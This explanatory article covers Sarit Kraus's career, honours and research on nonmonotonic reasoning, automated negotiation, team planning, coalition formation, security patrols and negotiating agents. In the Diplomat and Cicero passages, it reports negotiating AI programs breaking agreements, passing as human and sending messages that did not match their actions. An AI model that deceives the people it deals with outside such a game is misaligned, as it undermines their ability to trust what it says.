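# Sarit Kraus: career, research on multi-agent systems and leadership in artificial intelligence

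## Who is Sarit Kraus, and what posts and honours has she held?

Sarit Kraus (b. 1960) is a professor of computer science at Bar-Ilan University in Ramat Gan, Israel. She works on artificial intelligence, particularly programs that reason, negotiate and cooperate with each other and with people.

### Some basic terms

In this field, an *agent* is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. A robot vacuum cleaner that picks the next room to clean and returns to its charger when the battery runs low is a simple agent, but a washing machine that runs a fixed cycle is not. A *multi-agent system* consists of several agents, sometimes including people, whose actions affect one another. Driverless and human-driven cars at a crossroads form such a system.

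A *self-interested agent* serves its own goals or its owner's, and cooperates only when that helps achieve them. For example, a program that haggles over a used car for a buyer will accept a price that pleases the seller only if it is also good enough for the buyer. The term doesn't imply greed, since the owner could be a charity.

To compare outcomes, such a program needs a *utility*, a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. A commuter might give 10 to arriving on time and 6 to arriving ten minutes late. A train that is on time half the time and ten minutes late the other half is then worth 8 on average, and the commuter should prefer it to a bus that is always ten minutes late.

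When several agents each pursue their own utility, the best choice for one depends on what the others do. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. Formally, if *u*ᵢ is the utility of agent *i*, *s*ᵢ its strategy and *s*₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone else, then *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) for every agent *i* and every alternative strategy *t*ᵢ. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium because a driver who alone switches to the left risks a crash. The same is true of everyone driving on the left, so the definition alone does not determine what a group of agents will do.

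Kraus worked with her doctoral adviser on *nonmonotonic reasoning*, a topic from logic. In this kind of reasoning, a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, you might conclude that the library is open because it is Tuesday, then drop that conclusion when you learn that this Tuesday is a public holiday. In classical logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after you add more, a property logicians call monotonicity.

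### Training in Jerusalem

Kraus grew up in Haifa and took all three of her degrees at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists a BSc in mathematics and computer science in 1982 and an MSc in computer science in 1983, both with distinction, and a PhD in computer science in 1989. The computer scientist Daniel Lehmann supervised her master's and doctoral theses. The master's thesis was "Decision Procedures For Time and Chance". A decision procedure is an algorithm that determines whether a given formula of a logic holds. The doctoral thesis was "Planning and Communication in a Multi Agent Environment", and her doctoral research included a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and bargaining. She also taught at the university, as a teaching assistant in 1983 and as an instructor from 1984 to 1988.

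Sources differ slightly on the date of Kraus's doctorate. The usual date is 1989, as in her CV, but Bar-Ilan University's research portal gives 30 June 1988. *Prof. Sarit Kraus*, the profile accompanying her 2010 EMET Prize, an Israeli award for academic and professional achievement, also dates the degree to 1989, but it places her two years at the University of Maryland, which began in 1988, after she completed the doctorate. Most likely she finished the work in 1988 and received the degree the following year.

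### Bar-Ilan University

Kraus has worked in Bar-Ilan's computer science department since 1991, when she joined as a senior lecturer, the rank below associate professor. She became an associate professor in 1995 and a full professor in 2001, and chaired the department from 2016 to 2018. In 2023 she became dean of the Faculty of Exact Sciences, which covers physics, chemistry, mathematics and computer science and has more than 2,000 students.

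Kraus is no longer dean of Bar-Ilan University's Faculty of Exact Sciences, although several pages still list her in the post. Her CV dates the deanship "2023- present", and the university kept an older faculty page online with her name and the dean's office telephone number. The current dean is Aviad Frydman, a physicist who studies superconductors, according to the university's *Dean of the Faculty of Exact Sciences, Prof. Aviad Frydman*. Frydman also signs as dean in *Dean’s Message* on the faculty's website.

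The university gives no date for the handover. Frydman chaired the physics department until 2025 and was signing as dean by April 2026, so the change probably happened between those dates. On her homepage in September 2026, Kraus described herself as professor and "Head of the Artificial Intelligence Research" at Bar-Ilan and did not mention the deanship, which fits this timing.

### The Maryland connection

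Kraus had a second academic base at the University of Maryland for nearly thirty years. She first went there in 1988 as a faculty research assistant in the computer science department and the university's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS). After a summer at Stanford in 1989, she returned to Maryland as a visiting assistant professor for 1989–1990.

In 1991, the year she started at Bar-Ilan, Kraus also took a secondary post at UMIACS as an adjunct assistant professor. Her rank there rose in step with her rank at Bar-Ilan. She became an adjunct associate professor in 1995 and an adjunct professor in 2001, a post she held until 2017. She returned to UMIACS as a visiting associate professor in 1997–1998.

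These dates come from the CV, and other sources do not all agree with them:

- Academia Europaea's *Sarit Kraus*, her profile at a European academy of scholars, has the adjunct professorship running from 2001 to the present. Someone last edited the profile in August 2023.
- ACM SIGAI's *Sarit Kraus (2007 Autonomous Agents Research Award)* (2024) has her as adjunct professor in the present tense. ACM SIGAI is the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing.
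- UMIACS (2015) used another title, "visiting professor", in a news item of January 2015.
- UMIACS's *Sarit Kraus*, an undated page from one of the institute's laboratories, has "visiting professor" too.

Kraus's CV is the best guide here, because it has entries as late as 2025 and she has no obvious reason to give an end date for a post she still holds. The ACM SIGAI text is the 2007 award citation, which the group put on its website in 2024. The Academia Europaea profile has a recent date, but its list of her honours stops at 2011, so its "present" is probably more than a decade old. The two titles look like names for the same standing arrangement, since Maryland was calling her a visiting professor when, by her own account, she was an adjunct professor.

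From 1995 to 1997, Kraus and Jonathan Wilkenfeld, of the University of Maryland's department of government and politics, held a grant from the United States Institute of Peace for a project on crisis negotiation. She also sat on the committees of four doctoral theses there between 2008 and 2015.

### Prizes and fellowships

Most of her major honours can be checked on the awarding bodies' own pages. The organisation that runs the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) lists both of her IJCAI awards, and ACM SIGAI has the full citation for her 2007 research award. IFAAMAS, the foundation that runs the main conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems (AAMAS), lists her two prize-winning papers. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* (AIJ) has the citation for her newest award, from 2026.

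The wording below for the 2002 and 2008 fellowships and the Athena Lecturer award comes from the CV. The Emet Prize profile confirms both fellowships, and Bar-Ilan University's *President’s Report 2022* (2022) confirms her membership of the Israel Academy.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Computers and Thought Award | IJCAI | A program that plays Diplomacy; game theory and non-classical logics for automated negotiation; theory and practice of nonmonotonic reasoning |
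| 2002 | Fellow | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | Modelling of negotiation, collaboration and nonmonotonic reasoning, in theory and in applications |
| 2007 | Autonomous Agents Research Award | ACM/SIGART (now ACM SIGAI) | Formal models of multi-agent systems: negotiation, coalition formation, cooperative search, shared plans; service to the field |
| 2007 | Influential Paper Award | IFAAMAS | "Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Actions" (1996), with Barbara Grosz |
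| 2008 | Fellow | European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence (ECCAI, now EurAI) | Significant, sustained contributions to AI in Europe (the general criterion for fellows) |
| 2010 | EMET Prize | A.M.N. Foundation, under the auspices of the Prime Minister of Israel | Expertise in AI; contributions to autonomous agents and multi-agent systems |
| 2012 | Member | Academia Europaea | Election to the informatics section; no individual citation |
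| 2014 | Influential Paper Award | IFAAMAS | "Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation" (1998), with Onn Shehory |
| 2014 | Fellow | ACM | Multi-agent systems, human-agent interaction and nonmonotonic reasoning |
| 2020–2021 | Athena Lecturer | ACM | Foundational contributions in the same areas and in autonomous agents; service and leadership |
| 2021 | Member | Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities | Election; no individual citation |
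| 2023 | Award for Research Excellence | IJCAI | Interactions among self-interested agents; automated negotiation; coalition formation and teamwork |
| 2026 | Classic Paper Award | AIJ | "Nonmonotonic reasoning, preferential models and cumulative logics" (1990), with Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor: a common framework for earlier approaches |

In the table, *automated negotiation* means bargaining in which at least one party is a program, and a *coalition* is a group of agents that agree to carry out a task together.

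Kraus's CV dates her ACM fellowship to 2015, while ACM SIGAI's *ACM Fellows* gives 2014. Both dates have a basis because the ACM named her to its 2014 class of 47 fellows and held the ceremony in June 2015, as UMIACS reported at the time.

Kraus has won two IJCAI awards. The Computers and Thought Award goes to outstanding young scientists, and she and Stuart Russell both received it in 1995, when she was still a senior lecturer. The Award for Research Excellence is for consistently high-quality research over a whole career. Only four people have won both: Hector Levesque, Russell, Kraus and Nicholas Jennings, who won his second in 2026. Kraus was also the second woman to win the Award for Research Excellence, after Barbara Grosz, her co-author on the 1996 paper.

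IJCAI overstated Kraus's role when it honoured her in 2023 for, among other things, "creating the field of automated negotiation", a phrase Smith (2023) repeated when announcing the prize in *Congratulations to the #IJCAI2023 award winners*. Two older papers on the subject have won IFAAMAS's influential paper award. Randall Davis and Reid Smith's 1983 paper treats negotiation as a model for distributed problem solving. "Deals Among Rational Agents", which Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth published in 1985, four years before Kraus received her doctorate, won in the same year as her paper with Grosz. ACM SIGAI's 2007 statement that she "pioneered" techniques for computational negotiation is easier to defend, as is the more modest claim in the Emet Prize profile that she was among the first to bring game theory into AI.

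The grounds for the awards have also changed over time. They included negotiation and nonmonotonic reasoning from the first award, in 1995. Interaction between agents and people, which now takes up much of her research, was first mentioned separately in the 2014 ACM fellowship. The 2023 citation left out nonmonotonic reasoning, but AIJ gave its 2026 award to the 1990 paper on that subject.

Kraus also won an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council in 2011 for the project "Computers Arguing with People". In 2009, the city of Los Angeles gave her and colleagues at the University of Southern California a special commendation for ARMOR, a security scheduling system. Her CV also lists two IBM faculty awards (2001 and 2020), an honorary degree from HIT in 2019 and a dozen best-paper prizes, including two from the AAMAS conference, in 2008 and 2011.

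### Doctoral students

Kraus lists 33 former doctoral students in her CV, the first from 1996 and the latest from 2025, and four current ones. She supervised ten of the 33 jointly with colleagues. She also lists eight postdoctoral researchers and 70 former master's students.

The later careers of Kraus's doctoral students are recorded mainly for the first half of the list. According to a tribute written for the EMET Prize, which appears in Academia Europaea's *Other Information*, 16 had completed their doctorates by 2010, which matches the CV. Of those 16, seven held faculty posts at Israeli universities and colleges, and another seven worked as research scientists in companies and research centres in Israel and the United States. The tribute is full of superlatives, but a prize committee could easily have checked these figures.

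Onn Shehory, who finished in 1997, co-wrote with Kraus the coalition paper that won the 2014 IFAAMAS award. Ariel Felner (2001) wrote his thesis on search techniques. In 2020 AIJ gave its Prominent Paper Award to Felner and three co-authors for work done without Kraus, a method of planning collision-free routes for many agents at once that is used in automated warehouses, aircraft towing and video games. Noa Agmon, who wrote her 2008 thesis on teams of cooperating robots, is now also a researcher at Bar-Ilan. She and Kraus jointly supervised Mor Sinay's doctorate, completed in 2020.

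## What are her main theoretical results, and what came of them?

Kraus's best-known theoretical papers deal with five problems: how a program can draw conclusions it may later have to withdraw, how agents with competing interests can agree without wasting time, what several agents need to share a plan, how a large group can split into teams, and how guards should randomise their patrols. She worked on each problem with different collaborators.

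### Conclusions that allow exceptions

By the late 1980s, researchers had built several systems for nonmonotonic reasoning. In one of them, default logic, a program applies a rule such as "birds fly" whenever the result is consistent with what it has concluded so far. The systems had little in common except that none was monotonic, and nobody had a general framework for comparing them.

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990), looked for properties that such systems ought to have. Kraus did the work at the Hebrew University, where Magidor was in the mathematics department. The basic unit of the paper is a statement of the form α |∼ β, which means "if α, normally β". Five rules define what the authors call *cumulative* reasoning:

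- **Reflexivity:** α |∼ α. If it is raining, then normally it is raining.
- **Left logical equivalence:** if α and β are logically equivalent and α |∼ γ, then β |∼ γ. Rewording a premise makes no difference.
- **Right weakening:** if α logically implies β and γ |∼ α, then γ |∼ β. Anyone who expects heavy rain must also expect rain.
- **Cut:** if α |∼ β and (α and β) |∼ γ, then α |∼ γ. Suppose you expect rain tonight, and you expect the horse Fireball to win tomorrow if it rains. Then you expect Fireball to win.
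- **Cautious monotonicity:** if α |∼ β and α |∼ γ, then (α and β) |∼ γ. Suppose you expect rain tonight and also expect Fireball to win. Then you should still expect Fireball to win once the rain has come.

The logician Dov Gabbay had already proposed reflexivity, cut and cautious monotonicity as minimal conditions. Together, cut and cautious monotonicity mean that learning something you already expected changes none of your other conclusions. This matters in practice because a program that keeps learning new facts should not have to rebuild all its beliefs each time.

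Adding one more rule, "or", gives *preferential* reasoning. Under this rule, if α |∼ γ and β |∼ γ, then (α or β) |∼ γ. For example, if you think the party will be great if John comes, and also if Cathy comes, you should expect a great party when you hear that at least one of them is coming.

The paper pairs these rules with a type of model adapted from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. A preferential model is a set of states, each a complete description of a possible situation, with an ordering that makes some states more normal than others. The notation *s* ≺ *t* means that *s* is more normal than *t*. The ordering must be transitive, no state can be more normal than itself, and two states may be unranked relative to each other. A technical condition also rules out endless sequences of ever more normal states. In such a model, α |∼ β holds if β is true in all of the most normal states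 where α is true.

The standard example has three premises: penguins are normally birds, penguins normally don't fly, and birds normally fly. If you read these as classical statements without exceptions, they imply that there are no penguins. A preferential model can satisfy all three with a penguin in it:

| State | Normality |
|---|---|
| A bird that flies and is not a penguin | Most normal |
| A penguin that is a bird and does not fly | Less normal |
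| A penguin that is a bird and flies | Least normal |

Birds normally fly because the bird flies in the first state, which is the most normal one that contains a bird. That state contains no penguin, so what penguins normally do depends on the second, in which the penguin stays on the ground. The rules give the same answer. From "penguins are normally birds" and "penguins normally don't fly", cautious monotonicity yields "penguins that are birds normally don't fly". The more specific information takes precedence without anyone having to program a priority between the premises. It also follows that birds are normally not penguins.

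The main theorem is that a set of "normally" statements obeys the six rules exactly when some preferential model generates it. So you can show that a conclusion follows by deriving it from the rules, or show that it doesn't by finding a model in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. Kraus and her colleagues acknowledged that the philosopher Ernest Adams had studied the same rules in the 1970s as a logic of conditionals, with a probabilistic interpretation.

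The main limitation of preferential reasoning is that it is too cautious. It doesn't let you conclude from "birds normally fly" that green birds normally fly, because some preferential model makes green birds an exception. A useful program has to ignore irrelevant details like color. Kraus and her coauthors wanted a further principle, *rational monotonicity*, under which a new fact can overturn a conclusion only if you had expected that fact to be false. They left open how to guarantee it. Lehmann and Magidor addressed this problem in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* They defined the "rational closure" of a set of "normally" statements, proved that every finite set has one, and gave an algorithm to compute it.

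The rules also fit badly with an obvious reading of "normally" as "with probability above some threshold". Suppose the threshold is 90%, the chance of rain is 92%, and Fireball has a 92% chance of winning if it rains. If the horse always loses in dry weather, its overall chance of winning is only about 85%, so cut fails. The authors knew this and accepted cut anyway, so a long chain of plausible steps counts as just as secure as its first premise.

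### Bargaining against the clock

The logic concerns one reasoner. Kraus's work on negotiation adds a second agent with different interests and accounts for the time the two spend bargaining. Two programs that share a communication line or a database may both gain from an agreement, but if they bargain too long, they will miss the deadlines that made it worth having.

Kraus developed her approach with Wilkenfeld, the political scientist from Maryland, and Gilad Zlotkin, then at the Hebrew University. The three published the main version in *Multiagent negotiation under time constraints* (1995). It builds on the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers. One agent makes an offer, and the other can accept it, reject it or opt out, which ends the negotiation without a deal. If the second agent rejects the offer, it makes its own in the next period.

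Each agent's utility depends on both the outcome and when it is reached. Longer negotiations may benefit an agent that is already using a machine, while they hurt the agent waiting to use it. Kraus and Wilkenfeld had studied this kind of asymmetry in a hostage crisis, where either side could also break off the talks.

You might expect the agent that gains from delay to stall. A small invented example shows why it may not. Agents H and W have to divide 100 hours on a telescope that H is now using. Each period of delay gives H a benefit of 3 and costs W 5. W can also walk out, which is worth 30 to W in period 1, 22 in period 2 and 14 in period 3. A walkout leaves H with only 20. H makes the offers in periods 1 and 3, W makes the offer in period 2, and a rejection in period 3 counts as a walkout. To solve the game, start at the end and work backwards:

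| Period | Who offers | Hours W gets | Utility of W | Utility of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | H | 24 | 24 − 10 = 14 | 76 + 6 = 82 |
| 2 | W | 21 | 21 − 5 = 16 | 79 + 3 = 82 |
| 1 | H | 30 | 30 | 70 |

In period 3, W will accept 24 hours, since that is as good as walking out. H can therefore hold out for a utility of 82 in period 2, which leaves W with 21 hours. But in period 1, W can get 30 by walking out, compared with 16 by waiting. H would prefer to reach period 3, but W would leave first, so H offers 30 hours immediately and W accepts.

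Game theorists call such a solution a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. The strategies form an equilibrium from every point in the negotiation onwards, so no agent relies on a threat it would not carry out. *Multiagent negotiation under time constraints* presents such equilibria for dividing resources and distributing tasks. Agents with simple and stable strategies reach efficient agreements without delay, even when the environment changes during the negotiation. The model covers situations in which agents know everything relevant and some in which they lack information about each other.

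But quick agreement requires the agents to work out the consequences of each move, know the rules and know each other's utilities well enough. Memory also matters. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) uses a simpler bargaining game to derive immediate agreement when both sides have perfect recall and to study the delays that arise when the agent receiving the offers is absent-minded. Private deadlines can cause worse delays. If two agents are splitting a fixed amount and neither knows the other's firm deadline, it can be rational for both to wait until the first deadline arrives, when the agent facing it concedes everything.

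The model still proved adaptable. Kraus and Wilkenfeld had already worked on a version for larger groups in 1991. In *Strategic negotiation in multiagent environments*, Kraus (2001) applied the approach to deciding where to store data, sharing resources, assigning tasks, reducing pollution and handling a hostage crisis. Kraus, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2008) also started from formal analysis of crises when they built an agent for simulated crisis negotiations.

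Its influence is harder to find on agents built from large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, warn that people who build such agents may waste effort on problems that multi-agent researchers have already addressed. Bargaining is an obvious candidate. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, cite Kraus's 1995 article and 2001 book only as background. Their protocol draws on 1998 work by Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings, and their benchmark for a good bargain comes from Rubinstein.

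Albayaydh and Zhao's experiments do bear on Kraus's assumptions, though. They ran 30 trials per condition with two LLMs. With a structured bargaining protocol, every negotiation ended in agreement, compared with about 97% and 93% in free conversation, so the protocol helped only a little. They also ran an auction in which the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. One model did so in every trial and the other in only 3.3% of them, although its bids were close to that value. A proof about rational agents is therefore not enough to predict what a particular LLM will do under the same rules.

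### Plans that belong to a group

Teammates have to act together, often before anyone has worked out all the details, whereas agents that bargain only need to settle who gets what. Kraus studied teamwork with Barbara Grosz of Harvard, who had published an earlier model, SharedPlans, with Candace Sidner in 1990. That version handled only joint activities that broke down directly into actions by single agents, and it didn't properly commit an agent to its partner's success.

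Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, rebuilt the model to remove these restrictions. In their account, a group has a collaborative plan when it meets three conditions:

1. The members mutually believe in a recipe, meaning a set of steps that would accomplish the task. Each member believes in the recipe, believes that the others do, and so on. The recipe can be incomplete.
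2. Each member intends that the group should carry out the task, and that the others should succeed in their parts.
3. The members have plans for the steps. A step for one agent needs an individual plan, and a step for several agents needs a smaller collaborative plan.

The running example is a dinner for which Kate makes mushroom puffs as the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. If they had only their individual plans, both might need the same pan at six o'clock, and nothing in Kate's plan would give her a reason to let Dan have it. Neither would have a plan for the dessert, because making it together is a different action from making it alone.

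Grosz and Kraus fill the gap with two kinds of intention. Kate *intends to* make the appetizer, which commits her to finding a recipe and eventually cooking. She also *intends that* Dan be able to make the lasagna. This doesn't commit her to cooking it, but it prevents her from adopting a conflicting plan for the pan, and it may lead her to help him or warn him about a problem. Each intention belongs to one agent, so the theory doesn't need a group mind or a special "we-intention" that exists only at the level of the team. This is also useful for engineering, because agents from different designers could work together if each met the specification.

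Much of the formal complexity comes from incomplete plans. Kate may know that she wants mushroom puffs but not have a recipe, so her plan includes finding one. If she can't do her part, the group may have to change the whole recipe. Agents in the model can also hire outsiders, as Kate and Dan might do for the floors when they renovate a house.

Because the theory is so general, it is a specification rather than a working program. Grosz and Kraus didn't intend anyone to run the formulas directly, and they didn't finish the work needed to prove that their logic is sound and complete. They also admit that it is too strong to assume an agent must believe it can do whatever it intends to do, since people often attempt things they may fail at. They would have preferred to use probabilities but had no suitable computational model.

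Others used the specification to design systems. Lochbaum's *A Collaborative Planning Model of Intentional Structure* bases a method for interpreting dialogue on it. To understand a remark, the program has to work out whether the remark starts a new part of the conversation, contributes to the current part or completes it. A shared plan helps by recording what the speakers are trying to do together. Another group used SharedPlans in an interface agent for booking air travel.

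### Splitting a crowd into teams

SharedPlans describes a team that already exists. Onn Shehory and Kraus studied how to form teams when there are many agents and many tasks, some of which need several agents. This is difficult because there are so many possible teams. Twenty agents can form 1,048,575 coalitions, and dividing the agents optimally requires considering how all these coalitions fit together.

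Shehory and Kraus's 1998 paper makes the problem manageable by capping the size of a coalition at some number *k*. With 20 agents and a cap of three, only 1,350 coalitions remain. The agents then run a greedy algorithm, one that takes the best immediate option at each step and never goes back:

1. The agents divide up the job of calculating what each permitted coalition would cost and which task it could do.
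2. Each agent looks through its share of the list and announces the coalition with the lowest cost per member.
3. All the agents adopt the cheapest of the announced coalitions. Its members take on their task and leave the pool.
4. The remaining agents delete every coalition that includes a departed member, update their figures and return to step 2.

No central computer is necessary, and if the process stops early, the teams formed so far can still do their work.

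For example, suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, can form coalitions of at most two members. The pair BC costs 3, AB and CD cost 4 each, AD costs 9, and every other coalition costs 10. BC forms first because it has the lowest cost per member, 1.5. A and D then have to work together, which brings the total cost to 12. The greedy choice of BC rules out the best division, AB and CD, which has a total cost of 8.

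If agents may belong to more than one coalition, such mistakes can raise the total cost to at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* times the lowest cost possible under the same cap, which is 1.5 times for *k* = 2 and about 2.3 times for *k* = 5. In the example, A could still join B, and D could still join C, after BC had formed. The total would be 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, within the limit of 12.

The guarantee comes from a standard analysis of greedy algorithms for covering a set, and it holds only if coalitions can overlap or costs are restricted in some other way. If each agent can join only one coalition, and the cost of AD rises to 90 and that of A or D working alone to 100, the algorithm chooses a division costing 93, although one costing 8 is still available.

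The cap on team size is also a limitation, because the guarantee compares the result only with other divisions into small teams. If the best solution needs a team of six and the cap is five, the algorithm can't find it, and the bound doesn't measure the group's loss. The method also assumes that agents care about the total for the whole group. It doesn't specify how members should divide their earnings, which self-interested agents would want to know before joining. Shehory and Kraus went on to study larger systems, including in a 1998 workshop paper with Osher Yadgar that used transportation as its example.

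### Randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport

An attacker can watch a fixed security patrol for a few weeks, then strike where there are no guards. People who vary a schedule by hand also tend to fall into patterns. Kraus worked on this problem with Milind Tambe and Fernando Ordóñez of the University of Southern California and their students. Their work led to ARMOR, a program that Los Angeles International Airport began using in 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints on its access roads and dog-team patrols in its terminals.

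ARMOR treats security as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. The police lead by choosing the probability of each patrol. The attacker may learn these probabilities but can't know where the guards will be on a given day.

A simple example has one patrol and two terminals. An attack causes damage of 6 at the first terminal and 3 at the second, but the patrol prevents all damage at the terminal it guards. If the patrol always guards the first terminal, the attacker goes to the second and causes damage of 3. Choosing by a fair coin toss is no better, since the attacker then goes to the first terminal and causes average damage of 6 × 1/2 = 3. The best plan is to guard the first terminal with probability *p*, and the second otherwise, so that both targets are equally attractive to the attacker: 6(1 − *p*) = 3*p*, so *p* = 2/3.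 This reduces the expected damage to 2.

The airport's version is harder because it has more places to guard and the police don't know what kind of attacker they face. The team therefore used a *Bayesian* Stackelberg game, which assigns a probability to each type of attacker, and developed a faster algorithm for solving it. The schedule depends on numbers the police supply, so if they misjudge what an attacker values, the program will produce the wrong one. The basic model also assumes that the attacker chooses rationally and that patrols go as planned. Kraus, Tambe and three co-authors addressed the second assumption in a 2013 paper on patrols that face disruption, which Kraus lists as a finalist for a best-paper award.

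There is good evidence that the airport used ARMOR, but much weaker evidence that it made the airport safer. The city's commendation in 2009 shows that the authorities valued it. Simulations can show that its schedules score better than uniformly random ones under the model, but an optimal schedule must score at least as well by definition. The effect on real attacks is much harder to measure, because attacks are so rare that a decade without one would prove little, and an attacker who gives up after watching the patrols leaves no record. A convincing test would need a comparable airport or period with conventional schedules, and some measure of security other than the number of attacks.

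Kraus has continued this line of research. She lists an Israel Science Foundation grant for 2020–2024 on coordination between defenders in security games, and another for 2024–2028, worth 660,000 shekels, on defending a city against a swarm of drones. The newer project uses a sequential Stackelberg game.

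## How do her agents negotiate with people and persuade them?

Kraus's bargaining model leads to quick agreement because both agents reason correctly to the end of the game. People often don't, because they have limited time, information and ability to calculate. Researchers call this *bounded rationality*, and it leads people to make choices that aren't the best available. People may also turn down money to punish an offer they find unfair.

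The ultimatum game shows why this matters. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. In theory, a responder who cares only about money should accept 1 shekel out of 100. But suppose that one person in twenty would accept 1 shekel, and nine in ten would accept 40. On average, the theoretically correct offer of 1 shekel would then earn the proposer 99 × 0.05, or about 5 shekels, while an offer of 40 would earn 60 × 0.9 = 54.

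Kraus met a similar problem when she, Wilkenfeld and colleagues built their agent for crisis negotiations, using the 1995 dispute between Spain and Canada over turbot fishing as the scenario. An agent that keeps to its equilibrium strategy in such talks tends to repeat the same offer. This frustrates the people on the other side, and the negotiation often ends without a deal, even when everyone has full information and the equilibrium is easy to compute. The team therefore added rules of thumb to make the agent more flexible.

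Raz Lin and Kraus argue in *Automated Negotiations*, a 2010 review, that researchers must test such agents on people. Lin was Kraus's doctoral student and then a postdoctoral researcher with her. Testing an agent against other programs isn't enough, they say, even if people designed those programs to imitate human limits. Whether participants think they are facing a person or a computer also matters. Lin and Kraus cite an ultimatum-game experiment in which people rejected unfair offers significantly more often when the offers came from other people than when they came from a computer.

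### Diplomat

Kraus's first agent for negotiating with people was Diplomat, a program from her doctoral research that plays the game Diplomacy. Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. Each turn, they negotiate, then privately write orders for their units to hold, move or support another unit. Players need allies to support their attacks, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

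Kraus and Lehmann pointed out in their 1988 overview, *Diplomat, an Agent in a Multi Agent Environment*, that a Diplomacy program has to choose intermediate goals and either explain them to possible allies or hide them. Chess programs don't face this problem. Kraus and Lehmann divided the work among five modules named after parts of a government. The fullest account, *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995), lists a Prime Minister, a Ministry of Defence, a Foreign Office, a Headquarters and Intelligence.

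Diplomat used a formal language with four kinds of message: declarations, questions, suggestions and answers. Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann (1989), in *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations*, explain how it judged suggestions. If England proposed an alliance against Germany, Diplomat made a quick estimate and kept talking if there was any hope of profit. A detailed suggestion, such as moving a Russian army from Warsaw to Galicia to help Turkey enter Serbia, took more work:

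1. Diplomat filled in missing details.
2. It looked for a complete strategy that fitted the suggestion and anything the two sides had already agreed.
3. It estimated what the strategy would gain or lose for itself and its partner.
4. It compared the result with other strategies, then answered or sent back a better suggestion.

It could evaluate more than 70% of the suggestions it received, and asked for more details about the rest.

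The program also estimated each player's personality from their moves and messages. It used a player's apparent loyalty and willingness to take risks to predict whether they would keep an agreement. Diplomat also had adjustable traits, including aggressiveness and loyalty, which influenced its partly random decisions about whether to keep its word. Since the developers could change these traits between games, opponents couldn't rely on what they had learned about it in earlier games.

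Kraus and her coauthors tested Diplomat over 100 game seasons and concluded that it played better than an experienced human. In 63 agreements it signed, it correctly predicted the ally's intentions 92% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers don't say how often allies kept their agreements. If allies kept 90% of them, a program that always predicted loyalty would have been right almost as often.

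After Meta presented its Diplomacy program Cicero in 2022, Kraus wrote on her homepage that Diplomat had played three games with people and won them all. If all seven players were equally good, the chance of winning three in a row would be (1/7)³, or 1 in 343, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But a program that wins only half its games would win three in a row one time in eight. Three wins are therefore too few to show whether Diplomat was good or outstanding, and they don't show how it would have done against stronger opponents. Lin and Kraus acknowledge that because the game took so long, there were too few experiments to reach statistical significance.

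Kraus also wrote that the people negotiating with Diplomat couldn't tell it was a computer. The 1989 paper says only that "many" players didn't guess which player was the computer, and the 2010 review says "most". These weaker claims are safer to rely on. Diplomat negotiated in a formal language, which made it much harder to detect than it would have been in an open conversation.

Her comparison of Diplomat with Cicero is historically fair. She noted that Diplomat, developed by a team of three people with a VAX computer, could already break agreements when needed, express its intentions and estimate how other players would behave. Cicero did the same using very different methods, including a language model that let it write ordinary English. According to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, Cicero placed in the top 10% of players over 40 online games,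 and its opponents mostly assumed it was human.

In later tests, Cicero's strategy was better than its communication. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* covers 24 games between Cicero and people. Cicero won 20 of them, but its messages often didn't match what it went on to do, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). Kraus returned to the subject in 2022 with a $200,000 grant from DARPA, the US defence research agency, for a project on negotiating alliances.

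### Bargaining with someone whose preferences you don't know

Diplomat could play only one game. Lin, Kraus, Wilkenfeld and James Barry designed the QOAgent to negotiate in many settings, and published the main account of it in 2008. It negotiates over several issues under a deadline. The rules for delay and walking out resemble those in Kraus's earlier model, but the parties can also ask questions and make promises that nobody can enforce. Each side keeps its preferences private.

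The QOAgent starts with a list of possible types of opponent, each with its own utility function. After every offer or reply, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type. Suppose the agent represents an employer and considers a job candidate equally likely to care mainly about promotion or mainly about starting pay. The candidate asks for faster promotion in return for a lower salary. If a promotion-minded candidate would make this offer with probability 0.6 and a pay-minded one with probability 0.2, the probability that the candidate cares mainly about promotion rises from 0.5 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

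A standard agent would choose the offer with the highest expected utility. This requires a good estimate of how likely the person is to accept each offer, which bounded rationality makes difficult. The QOAgent instead ranks offers qualitatively and uses a *maximin* rule, which picks the option whose lowest score is highest. In a simplified version, suppose one package scores 9 for the employer and 3 for the candidate, and another scores 7 and 6. The rule picks the second because its lower score is 6 rather than 3.

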